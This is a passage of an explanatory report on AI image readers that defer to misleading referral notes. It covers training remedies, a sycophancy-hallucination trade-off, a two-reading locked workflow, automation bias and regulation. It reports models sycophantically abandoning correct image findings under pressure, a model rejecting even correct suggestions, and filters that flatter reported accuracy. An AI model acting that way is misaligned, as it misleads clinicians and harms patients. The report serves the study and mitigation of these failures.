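If ordinary training lets a model succeed without using the image, developers can change the reward. Zafar and colleagues paired each training image with a very similar image that had a different correct answer. Their model, CORAL, received one point for a correct answer and half a point more if its answer changed when they swapped in the similar image. A model that gave the same answer to a question regardless of the image could not earn the extra half point.

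Accuracy on 400 questions rose by 6.7 points from the original model's 56.5%. But it also rose by 7.5 points when the image was blank, so the model may have learned more about the questions than about the images. Three of the four test benchmarks had also supplied training material.

The researchers also report that what they call the visual hallucination rate fell from 14% to 6%. This is the share of questions that a model gets wrong with the real image but right when the image is cut into squares and shuffled. A model can lower this rate by changing its answer less often, and CORAL gave the same answer to the real and shuffled images 70% of the time, up from 52%. CORAL still showed some real improvement. Shuffling changed nearly four times as many of its answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right, compared with about twice as many for the original model.

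CORAL is a reasonable first attempt at rewarding models for using the image, but its tests included no referral notes, correct or misleading. A model could learn to distinguish similar images and still defer to a doctor's suspicion when the image contradicts it.

Training can also remove the visible sign of a problem without fixing its cause. *Prompts Without Evidence* trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to prefer correct answers based on the records alone over any answer that mentioned MRI findings. Afterwards the model never mentioned MRI findings. Its F1 score with the records alone rose from 0.15 to 0.46, but with the scan included it fell from 0.72 to 0.48, below the 0.57 for calling everyone depressed. The training had penalised every mention of a scan, true or false. A developer who penalised every mention of a referral note could make the same mistake.

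### The trade-off between hallucination and sycophancy

A model that resists pressure doesn't necessarily base its answers on the image. Aranya and Desai tested six open models on 1,151 medical image questions and found that the models least prone to hallucination (output the image does not support) were the most sycophantic. Qwen3-VL had the best hallucination score on all three sets of questions, but it never kept its answer against all three kinds of pressure: a senior radiologist's disagreement, a unanimous panel and a supposed guideline. IDEFICS2 resisted best on two of the three sets, keeping 30% of its correct answers on one and 19% on the other, but had a worse hallucination score than all three specialist medical models.

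One possible explanation is that some models respond more strongly than others to all input, including both the image and the objection. Six models are too few to establish this. The hallucination score is also indirect, because Aranya and Desai calculated it from the models' uncertainty about slightly and heavily blurred images rather than by counting invented findings.

The pressure always pushed toward a wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether IDEFICS2 would also have rejected a good correction. A developer who retrains a model to resist users or to invent less should therefore recheck both its findings and its resistance afterwards.

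### Whether a remedy discards correct notes

In Park and Park's experiment, the correct statement raised accuracy by 10 points over the outline alone, and the false one lowered it by 29. A warning that made the model ignore both would prevent the 29-point loss but also remove the 10-point gain. With effects of that size, including the statements raises average accuracy only if fewer than about 26% of them are false.

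Dietrich's warnings, VIPER and CORAL have no published results with correct notes. The experiment with MRI mentions comes closest to measuring how much correction can reduce performance, and there performance with the extra material dropped sharply after retraining. Newer models also risk rejecting correct suggestions. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 rejected most of the suggestions, although half of them were correct.

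In the invented test of 400 cases, notes helped as long as fewer than 38% were misleading. A warning that halved both the gain from correct notes and the loss from misleading ones would not change that limit. The AI would be less influenced by notes but no better at telling correct ones from misleading ones.

A useful remedy has to reduce the harm from misleading notes by a larger proportion than the benefit from accurate ones. If a warning cuts the loss from 55 right answers to 20 and the gain only from 34 to 28, notes help overall as long as fewer than 58% are misleading. If a second warning cuts the loss by the same amount but the gain to 10, notes help only when fewer than 33% are misleading. Both warnings would score the same on a test that used only misleading notes.

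## Reading the image before the note

Warnings, filters and retraining all leave the model to weigh the note against the image. A hospital can also withhold the note until the AI has read the image. The software locks that first reading, and a second reading then uses the note. The idea is older than medical AI, and radiologists disagree about whether it works for human readers.

### The dispute among radiologists

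The subtitle of Griscom's *A suggestion* (2002) is "Look at the images first, before you read the history." Swensson and colleagues had made a similar case in 1985, in *The value of searching films without specific preconceptions*. Zhianpour and Janghorbani recommended the same order for brain scans. Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues (2024), in *Let us talk about mistakes*, list reading the images first as the remedy for framing bias, and add that the radiologist should finally recheck the findings in light of the referring diagnosis. *Influence of Prior Imaging Information on Diagnostic Accuracy for Focal Skeletal Processes* (2022) suggests that radiologists also consider judging the present scan before opening earlier ones, and mention any conflict in the report.

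In Elmore's mammography study, as described by the University of Washington, ten radiologists read mammograms from the same 100 women twice, five months apart, once with the full history and once knowing only the woman's age. The researchers showed five of the cases a third time with a deliberately false history. On average, four of the ten radiologists then changed an earlier diagnosis and one changed a biopsy recommendation, though some would probably have changed their minds anyway. Elmore's team thought that a history would be less likely to alarm or reassure radiologists who had already formed an impression of the mammogram. They did not test this, because they compared readings with and without a history but did not vary whether radiologists saw the history or the mammogram first.

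*Influence of clinical history on perception of abnormalities in pediatric radiographs* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1994) did compare the two orders, and the result went against Griscom's advice. Nine readers judged 64 chest and abdominal X-rays of children. They read each one with no history beyond age and sex, with a history given before viewing, and with the same history given afterwards. According to Castillo and colleagues, accuracy was 0.675 without the history, 0.745 with the history first and 0.693 with the history afterwards. The late history raised accuracy only about a quarter as much as the early history did, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

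A radiologist who follows Griscom's advice seems to lose most of the benefit of a good history. Knowing where a child hurts lets the radiologist look there while searching the film. Learning it afterwards means searching again, and the radiologist may be reluctant to change an answer already given.

But that experiment used appropriate histories, and the case for looking at the image first depends on what happens when the history is wrong. If reading a misleading note first lowers accuracy three times as much as reading a correct note first raises it, looking at the image first is better when more than a quarter of notes are misleading. If the two effects are equal, it is better only when more than half are misleading.

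It is uncertain how much a wrong note harms a reading. In Babcook's study, radiologists reported extra signs of bronchiolitis when the history suggested it. But in the 1986 experiment by Berbaum and colleagues, plausible but incorrect suggestions produced very few false positives, and readers given them described specific abnormalities as accurately as they did without a suggestion. Castillo's team rated that experiment poorly, so its results are only weakly reassuring.

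### Why a model can have both orders

The order of image and note is a dilemma for radiologists because they can't forget an image once they have seen it. A model that starts a fresh session has no memory of its earlier reading, so the software can run the same image once without the note and once with the note present from the beginning. In Berbaum's terms, the hospital gets the reading with no history and the reading with the history first, and it never needs the reading with the history afterwards.

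The advantage disappears if the developer runs both steps in one conversation, where the model describes the image, the software adds the note, and the model writes a final report with its first description still in the prompt. This recreates the late history. It also exposes the final report to two faults that earlier experiments found in models and that separate sessions avoid. Some models readily follow text that appears to be their own writing, so an error in the first description could remain in the final report even if the note is correct. Others abandon correct answers when a new message challenges them.

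Models differ in whether they gain as much as a person does from having the note at the start. In the chest X-ray test by Lee and colleagues, real indications raised accuracy by about six percentage points on average, so the note can provide a benefit worth preserving. Using separate sessions doesn't make the two readings independent, because the same model produces both. If it can't recognise a faint fracture, it may well miss it both times.

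### Withholding in forensic science and drug trials

Forensic scientists have a written procedure for this problem. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, FBI examiners wrongly identified a fingerprint from the scene as that of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and said they were 100% certain. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) reports that the examiners compared the two prints without first evaluating each alone. They also knew that Mayfield was on a watch list, and the colleagues who verified the match knew what the first examiner had concluded. An official review found that confirmation bias had contributed to the error.

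Linear sequential unmasking, which Dror and colleagues proposed in 2015 in the letter *Context Management Toolbox*, reverses that order. The examiner analyses the trace from the crime scene in isolation before seeing the suspect's sample. The examiner also states a level of confidence, and the procedure allows only limited changes after the comparison begins.

A later version covers all kinds of case information. Examiners or their managers rate each item by how strongly it pushes towards a conclusion, how open it is to interpretation and how relevant it is to the task. Quigley-McBride and colleagues use scales from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst. They give a suspect's confession 5 for biasing power, and 5 for irrelevance because a confession cannot change the ridges of a fingerprint. The print from the scene scores 1 on both.

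A suspected diagnosis is harder to classify because it has high biasing power, like the confession, but is relevant to what the radiologist should conclude. In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror (2025) argues that examiners should still receive relevant information that could bias them, but only after they have examined the evidence itself. One of Dror's reasons is double counting. If an eyewitness's account influences a DNA expert, a court that hears from both of them counts that account twice.

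The procedure has been argued for more than it has been tested. Quigley-McBride and colleagues wrote that discussion of it had so far been conceptual and that laboratories had to work out the details themselves. *Decision-making at the crime scene* (2026) says it is still unclear how investigators could apply it at a crime scene. Much of the supporting evidence shows that context biases examiners, which is a reason to try the procedure but doesn't measure how many errors it prevents.

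Drug companies have used a more exact version in trials of contrast agents and other substances that make disease visible on scans. In June 2004 the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, recommended a typical sequence for what it called sequential unblinding:

1. Readers interpret the images knowing nothing about the patient, and the sponsor locks their answers in a dataset.
2. Readers interpret the images again with specified clinical information, but without the final diagnosis, and the sponsor locks those answers too.
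3. The sponsor compares both sets with the reference standard.

The guidance called for a validated way to lock answers, so that nobody could revise them after learning more or hearing from the sponsor. It also called for sponsors to state beforehand what each step would test and which reading would count as the main result. Readers were to record image features separately from their interpretation. That rule is especially useful for an AI workflow, because a note may properly change how a mass is interpreted but should not change the features recorded for it.

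When its two readings disagree, a hospital has to decide what to tell the patient's doctor before it knows the right answer, whereas a trial can stop once it has measured the difference.

### A two-reading workflow

The following workflow adapts both procedures to an AI reader.

1. **Sort the note.** Software separates the facts needed to interpret the image (age, sex, past surgery, implanted devices and the site of any pain) from the suggested diagnosis and everything that implies it. It keeps the original text as well.
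2. **Run and lock an image-only reading.** The AI lists its findings, gives a probability for each important diagnosis and states any advice. The software stores the result with the time and the model version. If the note mentions surgery, a device or a painful spot, the AI does a further run with those facts alone, and the software locks that too.
3. **Run a full-note reading.** A fresh session receives the image and the entire note, but not the earlier answers.
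4. **Compare the two.** The software checks the findings first, then the probabilities and the advice. Where step 2 included a run with facts, that run is the one to compare.
5. **Show both readings,** with a label on each that states what the AI received.
6. **Send disagreements to a person,** who looks at the image before learning which reading used the note.

The hardest step is sorting the note into facts to give before the first reading and details to hold back until the full-note reading. "Right upper lobe removed" should be given early, because a reader who doesn't know about the operation may misinterpret the altered anatomy. "Removed for cancer" adds a disease, so the reason for the operation should wait. "Cough and fever" should also wait because it points to pneumonia, even though it names no disease. The site of pain can be given early, since location cues help readers search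 without suggesting what they will find.

When the software can't classify a phrase, it should withhold it. Withholding a fact by mistake causes an unnecessary disagreement that somebody will see, but letting a suggestion through can push both readings in the same direction with no visible sign of error. The software should also copy phrases exactly instead of rewriting them, so that a supervisor can check what the AI received.

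The earlier criterion for deference can define a disagreement. A person checks the image if, after the AI reads the note, a finding appears or disappears, its description changes, or the odds of the suggested diagnosis rise by more than the note's likelihood ratio. A smaller rise alone needs no review.

Some disagreements will be random. In the invented test of 400 cases, the first image-only run got 300 right, and a second got 9 of those wrong. Repeating the image-only reading on a sample of patients each month would show how many of the flagged cases come from this random variation.

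### The lung mass in the workflow

Take the invented 58-year-old man again, whose doctor wrote "cough and fever, likely pneumonia". The log for his chest X-ray might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Note as received | "cough and fever, likely pneumonia" |
| Facts for a separate run | None (no surgery, device or site of pain) |
| Model | Version and instructions recorded; both readings identical in these |
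| Image-only reading, locked 10:42:07 | Rounded, sharply edged mass high in the right lung. No sign of infection. Pneumonia 10%. Advise CT. |
| Full-note reading, locked 10:42:31 | Patchy shadowing high in the right lung, consistent with pneumonia. Pneumonia 80%. No further imaging. |
| Disagreement | Mass became patchy shadowing; CT advice missing; odds of pneumonia 36 times higher, against a limit of 2.25 |
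| Sent to | Duty radiologist, 10:43, with the note and both readings hidden |
| Radiologist's first impression, locked 10:51 | Sharply edged mass, right upper lobe. Advise CT. |
| Final report, signed 10:55 | Mass in the right upper lobe; urgent CT advised. No X-ray evidence of pneumonia, which does not exclude early infection. |
| Outcome | To be added after CT and any biopsy |

The probabilities alone would have been cause for concern, because the note justified raising the probability of pneumonia to about 20%, not 80%. The change in the findings is more serious, because a doctor who read only the second version would have no reason to order a CT scan and no way of knowing that the same AI had described a mass 24 seconds earlier.

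The final report also answers the doctor's question about pneumonia. The man has a cough and a fever, so she needs to know that a clear X-ray doesn't rule out an early infection. A report based only on the image might have left that out.

Over time, the log becomes a test set of real notes. Once follow-up scans and biopsy results come back, the hospital can count how often a reading changed from correct to wrong after the note was added, and how often it changed from wrong to correct. Patients who never have a follow-up scan will be missing from the count, so the hospital should also obtain reference readings for a random sample of cases in which the two readings agreed.

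### What the workflow costs

The AI has to run at least twice on every image, but people's time will usually cost more than the computing. Of the 1,000 invented patients with a "likely pneumonia" note, 200 have pneumonia. The image-only reading flags 170 patients with pneumonia and 80 without it, while the full-note reading flags 190 with it and 240 without. If every patient flagged from the image alone is also flagged with the note, the readings disagree on 180 patients, only 20 of whom have pneumonia. A radiologist reviewing the disagreements would therefore read nine films for each additional case of pneumonia.

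Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how well the radiologist reads those 180 films. If the radiologist is right on four in five of them, the final reports include 186 of the 200 pneumonias and 112 false alarms.

| Rule for the final answer | Pneumonias found, of 200 | False alarms, of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Use the image-only reading | 170 | 80 |
| Use the full-note reading | 190 | 240 |
| Radiologist decides disagreements, right four times in five | 186 | 112 |

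The review detects nearly as many pneumonias as the full-note reading, with fewer than half the false alarms. Compared with the image-only reading, it detects 16 more pneumonias but adds 32 false alarms. In this example, reporting pneumonia whenever either reading is positive would give the same result as the full-note reading, so showing both readings without a sensible way to resolve disagreements between them would bring back all 240 false alarms.

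Suppose a fifth of the notes in the invented set of 400 mixed cases are misleading. At the rates from that test, the two readings disagree on about 50 cases. The full-note reading is right in 33 of them and the image-only reading in 17. A reviewer therefore has to pick the right reading in about two-thirds of the disagreements to do as well as a hospital that always uses the full-note reading. Always using the image-only reading would get only 17 of the 50 right.

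Another 67 cases are wrong in both readings, if the AI makes the same mistake each time. They outnumber the disagreements, but none of them reaches the reviewer. The workflow catches errors that the note caused or corrected, but it can't detect an abnormality that the AI misses both times. Staff who learn to treat agreement between the readings as a second opinion will check those 67 cases less carefully than without the workflow.

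### When withholding does harm

The person who plans the scan needs to know the clinical problem to choose which part of the body to image, as Zhianpour and Janghorbani acknowledge, and to decide whether to give contrast. Withholding the note from that person can spoil the examination, so the workflow should begin after the images have been taken.

An image-only report can also leave out what the doctor most needs. In the studies by Aubin and by Cohen and Ellett, radiologists often did not mention an unusual artery or the tip of a feeding tube unless the request asked about it. The image-only reading should therefore never be the final report, even when it is accurate.

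Missing facts can mislead a reader as badly as a false suggestion. An AI that reads an image without the patient's history may assume a history, just as the radiologist assumed that the woman exposed to biomass smoke had had cancer. If the AI then reads the full note and gives the correct explanation, a reviewer who treats every change as deference will restore the error.

In Rickett's experiment, knowing the exact site of the symptoms helped readers diagnose subtle injuries, so a fracture that the AI reports only after it has the full note may be real. The reviewer has to check the bone in the image and can't judge the finding by when it appeared.

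In an emergency, waiting for a reviewer could hurt the patient more than a false alarm would. If either reading reports a bleed in the brain or a collapsed lung, the software should alert the treating team at once, with a warning if the readings disagree, and the review can follow. Withholding the note is also hard to justify when it contains only established facts. If a patient has a known tumour and needs its growth measured, the hospital gains little from having the AI find the tumour again first.

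### How clinicians respond to wrong AI output

The reviewer in this workflow is also open to suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms after giving them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. Experience reduced the effect without removing it, but because the figures only compare right advice with wrong advice, they don't show how the radiologists would have done alone.

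People also follow a machine's output when it contains no information. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), participants compared an unknown criminal's face with three possible matches. They judged a candidate to look more like the criminal when told that facial recognition software had found a greater similarity, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. In a separate task, they did the same for a candidate who had supposedly committed similar crimes before. All the candidates were innocent, yet 74% of participants identified one of them in the task with the scores and 57% in the task with the criminal histories. Some of these participants would have picked somebody anyway, and neither task involved radiology.

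The two tasks correspond to the two influences on a radiologist who uses an AI: the doctor's suspicion and the AI's answer. When the AI has deferred to the note, the radiologist sees the same suspicion twice, first in the doctor's words and then as an apparent finding. Dror calls the forensic equivalent a bias snowball, in which each person influenced by the earlier information makes it more persuasive to the next.

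Radiologists vary in how much they follow AI output, though. Those in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI too little weight overall, yet they became less accurate when it greatly overestimated the likelihood of a disease. A hospital can't assume that its radiologists are either too trusting or too sceptical, and some may be too trusting in one case and too sceptical in another.

A drafted report may be harder to resist than a grade or a mark on the image. A radiologist accepts the draft by signing it, but has to delete and rewrite sentences to reject it. If the draft omits a finding, the radiologist has no sentence to question. The draft is also written in the style of a finished report, which makes "consistent with pneumonia" look like a conclusion somebody reasoned their way to. A hospital can measure the effect by planting known errors in drafts for past cases and counting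 how many remain in the signed reports. It should count omissions separately from false statements, because a radiologist might correct most of the false statements but miss the omissions.

### Seeing the AI before or after reading

Griscom's question about the history also applies to the AI's output. If the radiologist sees the output first, it can draw attention to a faint abnormality, but it can also anchor the radiologist's judgment. If the radiologist reads the image first, the hospital gets an independent opinion, but the process takes longer. Sorantin and colleagues recommend forming an impression before looking at the computer's findings.

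The best-known trial to use that order is MASAI, a randomised trial of mammography screening described by Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. An AI scored the cancer risk of each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists read each examination first without the AI's marks, then with any it had made. Screening with AI detected 244 cancers (6.1 per 1,000 women), compared with 203 (5.1 per 1,000) in the group that had the standard two readings without AI. False positives did not rise, and the reading workload fell by almost half.

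MASAI shows that reading the image before seeing the AI's marks is practical on a large scale and compatible with a good result. It doesn't show that the order caused the result, because the AI group also differed in how many radiologists read each examination, and no group saw the marks from the start. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the image, which a radiologist can check in seconds, instead of giving a written diagnosis.

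Berbaum's experiment suggests that information may help little if it arrives after a reader has answered. The delay should matter less for a mark on the image than for a history, because a mark shows exactly where to look again. It could matter as much for a diagnosis without a location. An AI that gives its findings after the reader has answered should therefore point to the place on the image that supports each one.

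Reading first works only if the software enforces it. A busy radiologist who can see the AI's answer will look at it. The system can hide the output until the radiologist has recorded a short impression, then lock that impression as it locks the AI's. If recording takes ten seconds, a radiologist with 120 films a day spends an extra 20 minutes. A hospital that can't spare the time could require an impression only when the AI's readings conflict and for a random sample of other cases. Without the sample, the radiologist would know from the request that the readings conflict.

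A milder version of the forensic rule on later changes is worth adopting. Radiologists should be free to change their first impression after seeing the AI output or the note, since either can be right. But they should record the change and the reason in the log, such as "fracture line visible on second look at the fifth rib". If the only reason is "AI suggests pneumonia", the radiologist has not yet checked the image for signs of pneumonia.

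### What the display should tell the clinician

A clinician who can't tell whether the AI saw her note may count her own suspicion twice. If the screen shows "pneumonia: positive" either way, she also can't tell how likely the result is to be right. Among the 1,000 invented patients, a positive reading was right 68% of the time when the AI saw only the image and 44% of the time when it also saw the full note.

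The label should give the words that the AI received. "Read with clinical context" is too vague, because the context might have been the patient's age or a page of old reports. For the man with the lung mass, the display could put these lines side by side:

- **Read without the referral note:** sharply edged mass, right upper lobe; pneumonia 10%.
- **Read with "cough and fever, likely pneumonia":** patchy shadowing, right upper lobe; pneumonia 80%.
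- **Changed when the note was added:** the mass is no longer reported; the advice to have a CT scan is missing.

The third line saves the radiologist from comparing two long reports, in which the missing mass would be easy to overlook. The display should keep the two probabilities separate, because an average of 45% would look like mild uncertainty about pneumonia when the AI has given incompatible descriptions of the same shadow.

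Radiologists and referring doctors need different versions. The radiologist should see the image first, then the two readings in random order, and the labels last, because a radiologist who already suspects pneumonia will find it easy to prefer whichever reading agrees. The referring doctor receives only the signed report, where one sentence is enough, such as "The AI's reading used the referral note; the radiologist identified the mass before seeing the note." Some laws require human oversight, which depends on this information because a supervisor who doesn't know what the AI was told can't judge whether its agreement is evidence.

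## What regulators and reporting standards require

As of December 2026, no US, EU or UK authority seems to expressly require the maker of an AI reader to show that it withstands a misleading referral note. Several general duties could cover the problem. The closest is an EU rule on resilience to errors, which will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Makers must obey statutes and regulations, but they may depart from guidance if they can satisfy the regulator another way. Research checklists bind only authors whose journals require them.

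### Which software US law covers

In the United States, software that analyses a medical image to help diagnose disease is a medical device, and the FDA regulates it. In 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not be intended to "acquire, process, or analyze a medical image". It must also work with medical information such as symptoms and test results, support a professional's decision without directing it, and let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations. The FDA explains these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January 2026. The consultancy Innolitics transcribes the guidance in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

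An AI that reads medical images fails the first condition whether or not it also reads the referral note. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey quotes the radiology AI researcher Bill Lotter, who expected the new guidance to have little effect on tools that analyse images directly.

The exemption matters more for text tools that work before or after the AI reader. Some software turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a diagnostic recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against it if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and a professional reviews and finalises the text. If the software also analyses the image to produce the findings, the FDA treats it as a device. Suppose a radiologist dictates "sharply edged mass", and a summary tool that has read the referral note writes "consistent with pneumonia" in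 the impression. The tool has deferred to the note, but its maker may not have had to submit it for review. Software that condenses a patient's record into a clinical history before the scan may not need review either, because the FDA lists patient summaries as an example of an exempt function.

The FDA's plainest advice about showing faulty inputs to clinicians is in this guidance, so it applies to software the FDA does not regulate. The FDA advises makers who want the exemption to have their software flag "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". It also warns about automation bias, which it expects to increase when a decision is urgent. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will consider urgency and the level of automation when judging whether a professional can independently review a recommendation.

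### What the FDA asks of image detectors

Most image detectors reach the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For some detectors, including those for breast cancer on mammograms and lung nodules on X-rays, FDA regulations add binding conditions called special controls. The maker must show that the device "improves reader performance" in the intended patients. The test set must also include enough cases from important groups, such as those defined by "clinically relevant confounders". A maker could treat patients with misleading notes as one of these groups, but the regulation does not mention them.

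As in the invented reader study, a device could raise average accuracy, and so meet the first condition, while making clinicians easier to mislead.

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which is final but not binding, gives advice on meeting these conditions. It recommends that makers describe each study patient's relevant history and the reason for the scan, and report all the clinical information used by the people who set the reference standard. A reviewer could then find out whether those people had read the referral notes, although the FDA does not tell makers to withhold the notes from them.

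The guidance has no equivalent recommendation to report what the clinicians in the reader study knew about the patients. Makers should explain how the reading method relates to clinical practice. That explanation might cover the referral notes, but makers could give it without mentioning them. The FDA also lists six sources of bias, and suggestive text is not among them. The list does include context bias, which the FDA describes as the effect of an unusually high or low share of patients with disease.

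The FDA encourages stress tests, but these use harder images without changing the referral notes. A test of colon software, for instance, might include more small polyps. Adding misleading notes would extend the same idea to the text. As the FDA warns about stress tests, the results would not estimate performance in ordinary practice, because the cases are harder than usual.

This guidance covers only detection software. It excludes products that diagnose a lesion or alert staff to urgent scans, and the FDA recommends that makers of those products ask the agency what evidence they need.

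### The draft guidance on AI devices

The FDA comes closest to asking for a misleading-note test in its draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which covers AI devices of every kind. The draft recommends testing robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data", as appropriate to the risk. A wrong suspicion in a referral note is easy to foresee, so a reviewer could reasonably ask for the test. But a manufacturer could respond with tests on noisy images and different scanners, and the draft doesn't clearly require more.

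The draft's advice on monitoring has the same gap. The FDA suggests watching for corrupted input, such as "missing values, duplicate records, data type mismatches". The note "cough and fever, likely pneumonia" would pass all three checks even if the patient had a tumour.

Other recommendations in the draft would help more. Makers should describe every input, say whether a person or a machine enters it, and explain what happens if it is lost. They should also list the inputs that customers can configure and the likely effect on users' decisions. If a hospital can connect or disconnect the referral note, this list would alert the FDA to the difference between the versions with and without it. The FDA adds that makers may need to define their terms, because one system may record sex at birth under "sex" while another records the patient's own description. "Indication" also needs a definition,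 since it could contain a symptom, a suspected disease or the words "See Comments".

The FDA also warns about quality filters, using the example of two invented skin-disease apps that share a diagnostic model. One app rejects more photographs as low quality and appears more accurate, because many of those photographs were simply hard to diagnose. An AI reader that withholds its answer when the note and image conflict could appear more accurate for the same reason. In the invented test with 400 misleading notes, the AI got 245 cases right, or 61%. Suppose a filter withheld 100 answers, 80 of them wrong. The AI would then be right in 225 of the remaining 300 cases, or 75%, which is as good as its score without any note. The FDA recommends a worst-case analysis that counts every rejected case as a failure, which here gives 225 out of 400, or 56%.

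Makers don't have to follow the draft, and it may change. MedTech Dive reported that a final version was on the FDA's "B-list" for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. The agency will publish B-list documents if it has the resources, according to its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*. No final version seems to have appeared.

After release, device makers must already report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, and manage risks through their quality systems. However, the FDA generally requires a performance-monitoring plan for a 510(k) product only if the special controls for that type of device include one. Incident reports are a poor way to detect deference, because a doctor is unlikely to complain about an AI report that agrees with her. If the patient is later found to have cancer, the hospital may blame the image or the radiologist rather than the AI.

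### Products that draft reports

The FDA has more experience with products that detect abnormalities than with products that draft reports. In September 2026 it cleared a chest X-ray product from DeepHealth. The product uses a foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks) to detect and locate suspected abnormalities, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). A product that uses a foundation model therefore does not necessarily draft reports or read notes.

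Two products that draft radiology reports have received the FDA's breakthrough device designation, which gives a maker closer contact with the agency and priority in review. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes Aidoc's First Read, which writes preliminary text for chest X-rays. In November the developer of Harrison.Rad announced the designation for its own drafting software in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation comes at an earlier stage than clearance and is not evidence that the software handles referral notes safely.

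The FDA is still deciding how to regulate generative AI products. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed them in November 2024, and on 18 August 2026 the agency issued a discussion paper seeking comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper is not binding, but hospitals and researchers can respond by proposing a test with misleading referral notes before the FDA settles its expectations.

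### European Union

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation already requires makers of AI readers to analyse "known and foreseeable hazards", reduce the risks as far as possible, and show that the software performs reliably for its intended use. The regulation does not mention referral notes. But misleading text has changed models' answers in several published experiments, so a maker whose product reads notes would struggle to argue that the hazard was unforeseeable. A notified body, the independent assessor that reviews most diagnostic software before sale, could request a test on these grounds.

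The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body's review. Article 14, on human oversight, requires the maker to enable supervisors to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it. Supervisors must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", which the Act describes as the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. This addresses radiologists who rely too much on the AI, but deference occurs earlier, when the AI gives too much weight to the referring doctor's opinion. A maker could train radiologists to be sceptical of the AI without measuring how a referral note changes its output.

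Of these laws, Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, comes closest to a requirement. A high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those that arise from its interaction with people. A doctor's mistaken suspicion fits that description well. But the article sets no test or threshold and leaves such details to technical standards, and a maker could argue from the words "as possible" that some deference is unavoidable. The article also covers inputs designed to make a model fail, but that part concerns deliberate attacks, so it doesn't apply to a doctor who honestly suspects pneumonia.

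Article 13 of the EU AI Act also requires the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect the system's accuracy. A maker that has found a large drop in accuracy with misleading notes would have difficulty leaving it out. Under Article 26, a hospital that controls the input data must make sure the data are relevant to the system's purpose. A suspected diagnosis is relevant even when it is wrong, so the hospital does not have to check every suspicion before sending the note.

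None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It delayed the duties for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same new date for AI in products under the EU's product-safety laws.

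The AI Act lets makers combine its paperwork with their medical device file. Besides the delay, Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a mechanism that lets the EU limit particular AI Act duties in certain sectors, including medical devices, where the sector's own law gives equivalent protection. If officials decide that the Medical Device Regulation's general wording on hazards is equivalent to Article 15, that article's more specific duty of resilience may never fully apply to AI readers.

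### United Kingdom and the international principles

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older European directives. The regulations require makers to validate software according to the state of the art and manage its risks. Since June 2025, stricter rules have also required makers to monitor devices after sale. The MHRA does not appear to have asked for tests with misleading referral notes under either set of rules. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

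In September 2025 the MHRA announced a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. It also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which makers test new products under its supervision. One of the first projects, by Philips, used AI to write the impression of a radiology report. A similar project would be a good place to test AI with misleading referral notes, because the regulator and the maker could work out the method together before either had to apply it to a product on sale.

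The MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published ten voluntary principles of good machine learning practice in 2021. The seventh, which the FDA quotes in its draft on AI devices, recommends that makers consider "the performance of the Human-AI Team" and not just the model in isolation. The eighth recommends testing under clinically relevant conditions and mentions potential confounding factors. These two principles support a reader study in which both the clinician and the AI receive notes, some of them wrong, but a maker could fully follow the principles using only correct notes.

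### What researchers have to report

Research checklists can help a buyer see what a published study tested, though they cannot make a company test its product. STARD 2015, a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, includes items on whether the readers of the test had clinical information and whether the people who set the reference standard had it. The second item would reveal when the AI and the reference standard both follow the same note. But authors need only report whether the information was available, not what the notes contained or how many were wrong. STARD-AI, published in 2025, adds items on data and AI models.

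QUADAS is a tool for judging published studies. The original 2003 version includes an item on whether readers had the same clinical data as they would have in practice, which would catch a study that used only complete, accurate histories. The 2011 revision, QUADAS-2, replaced that item with a broader judgement about whether the way researchers carried out and interpreted the test matches the reviewer's question.

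A test in which every note is misleading would poorly measure how well the AI performs in practice, because no hospital's notes are all wrong. A maker should therefore report that test's results alongside results from a test with a realistic mix of accurate and misleading notes.

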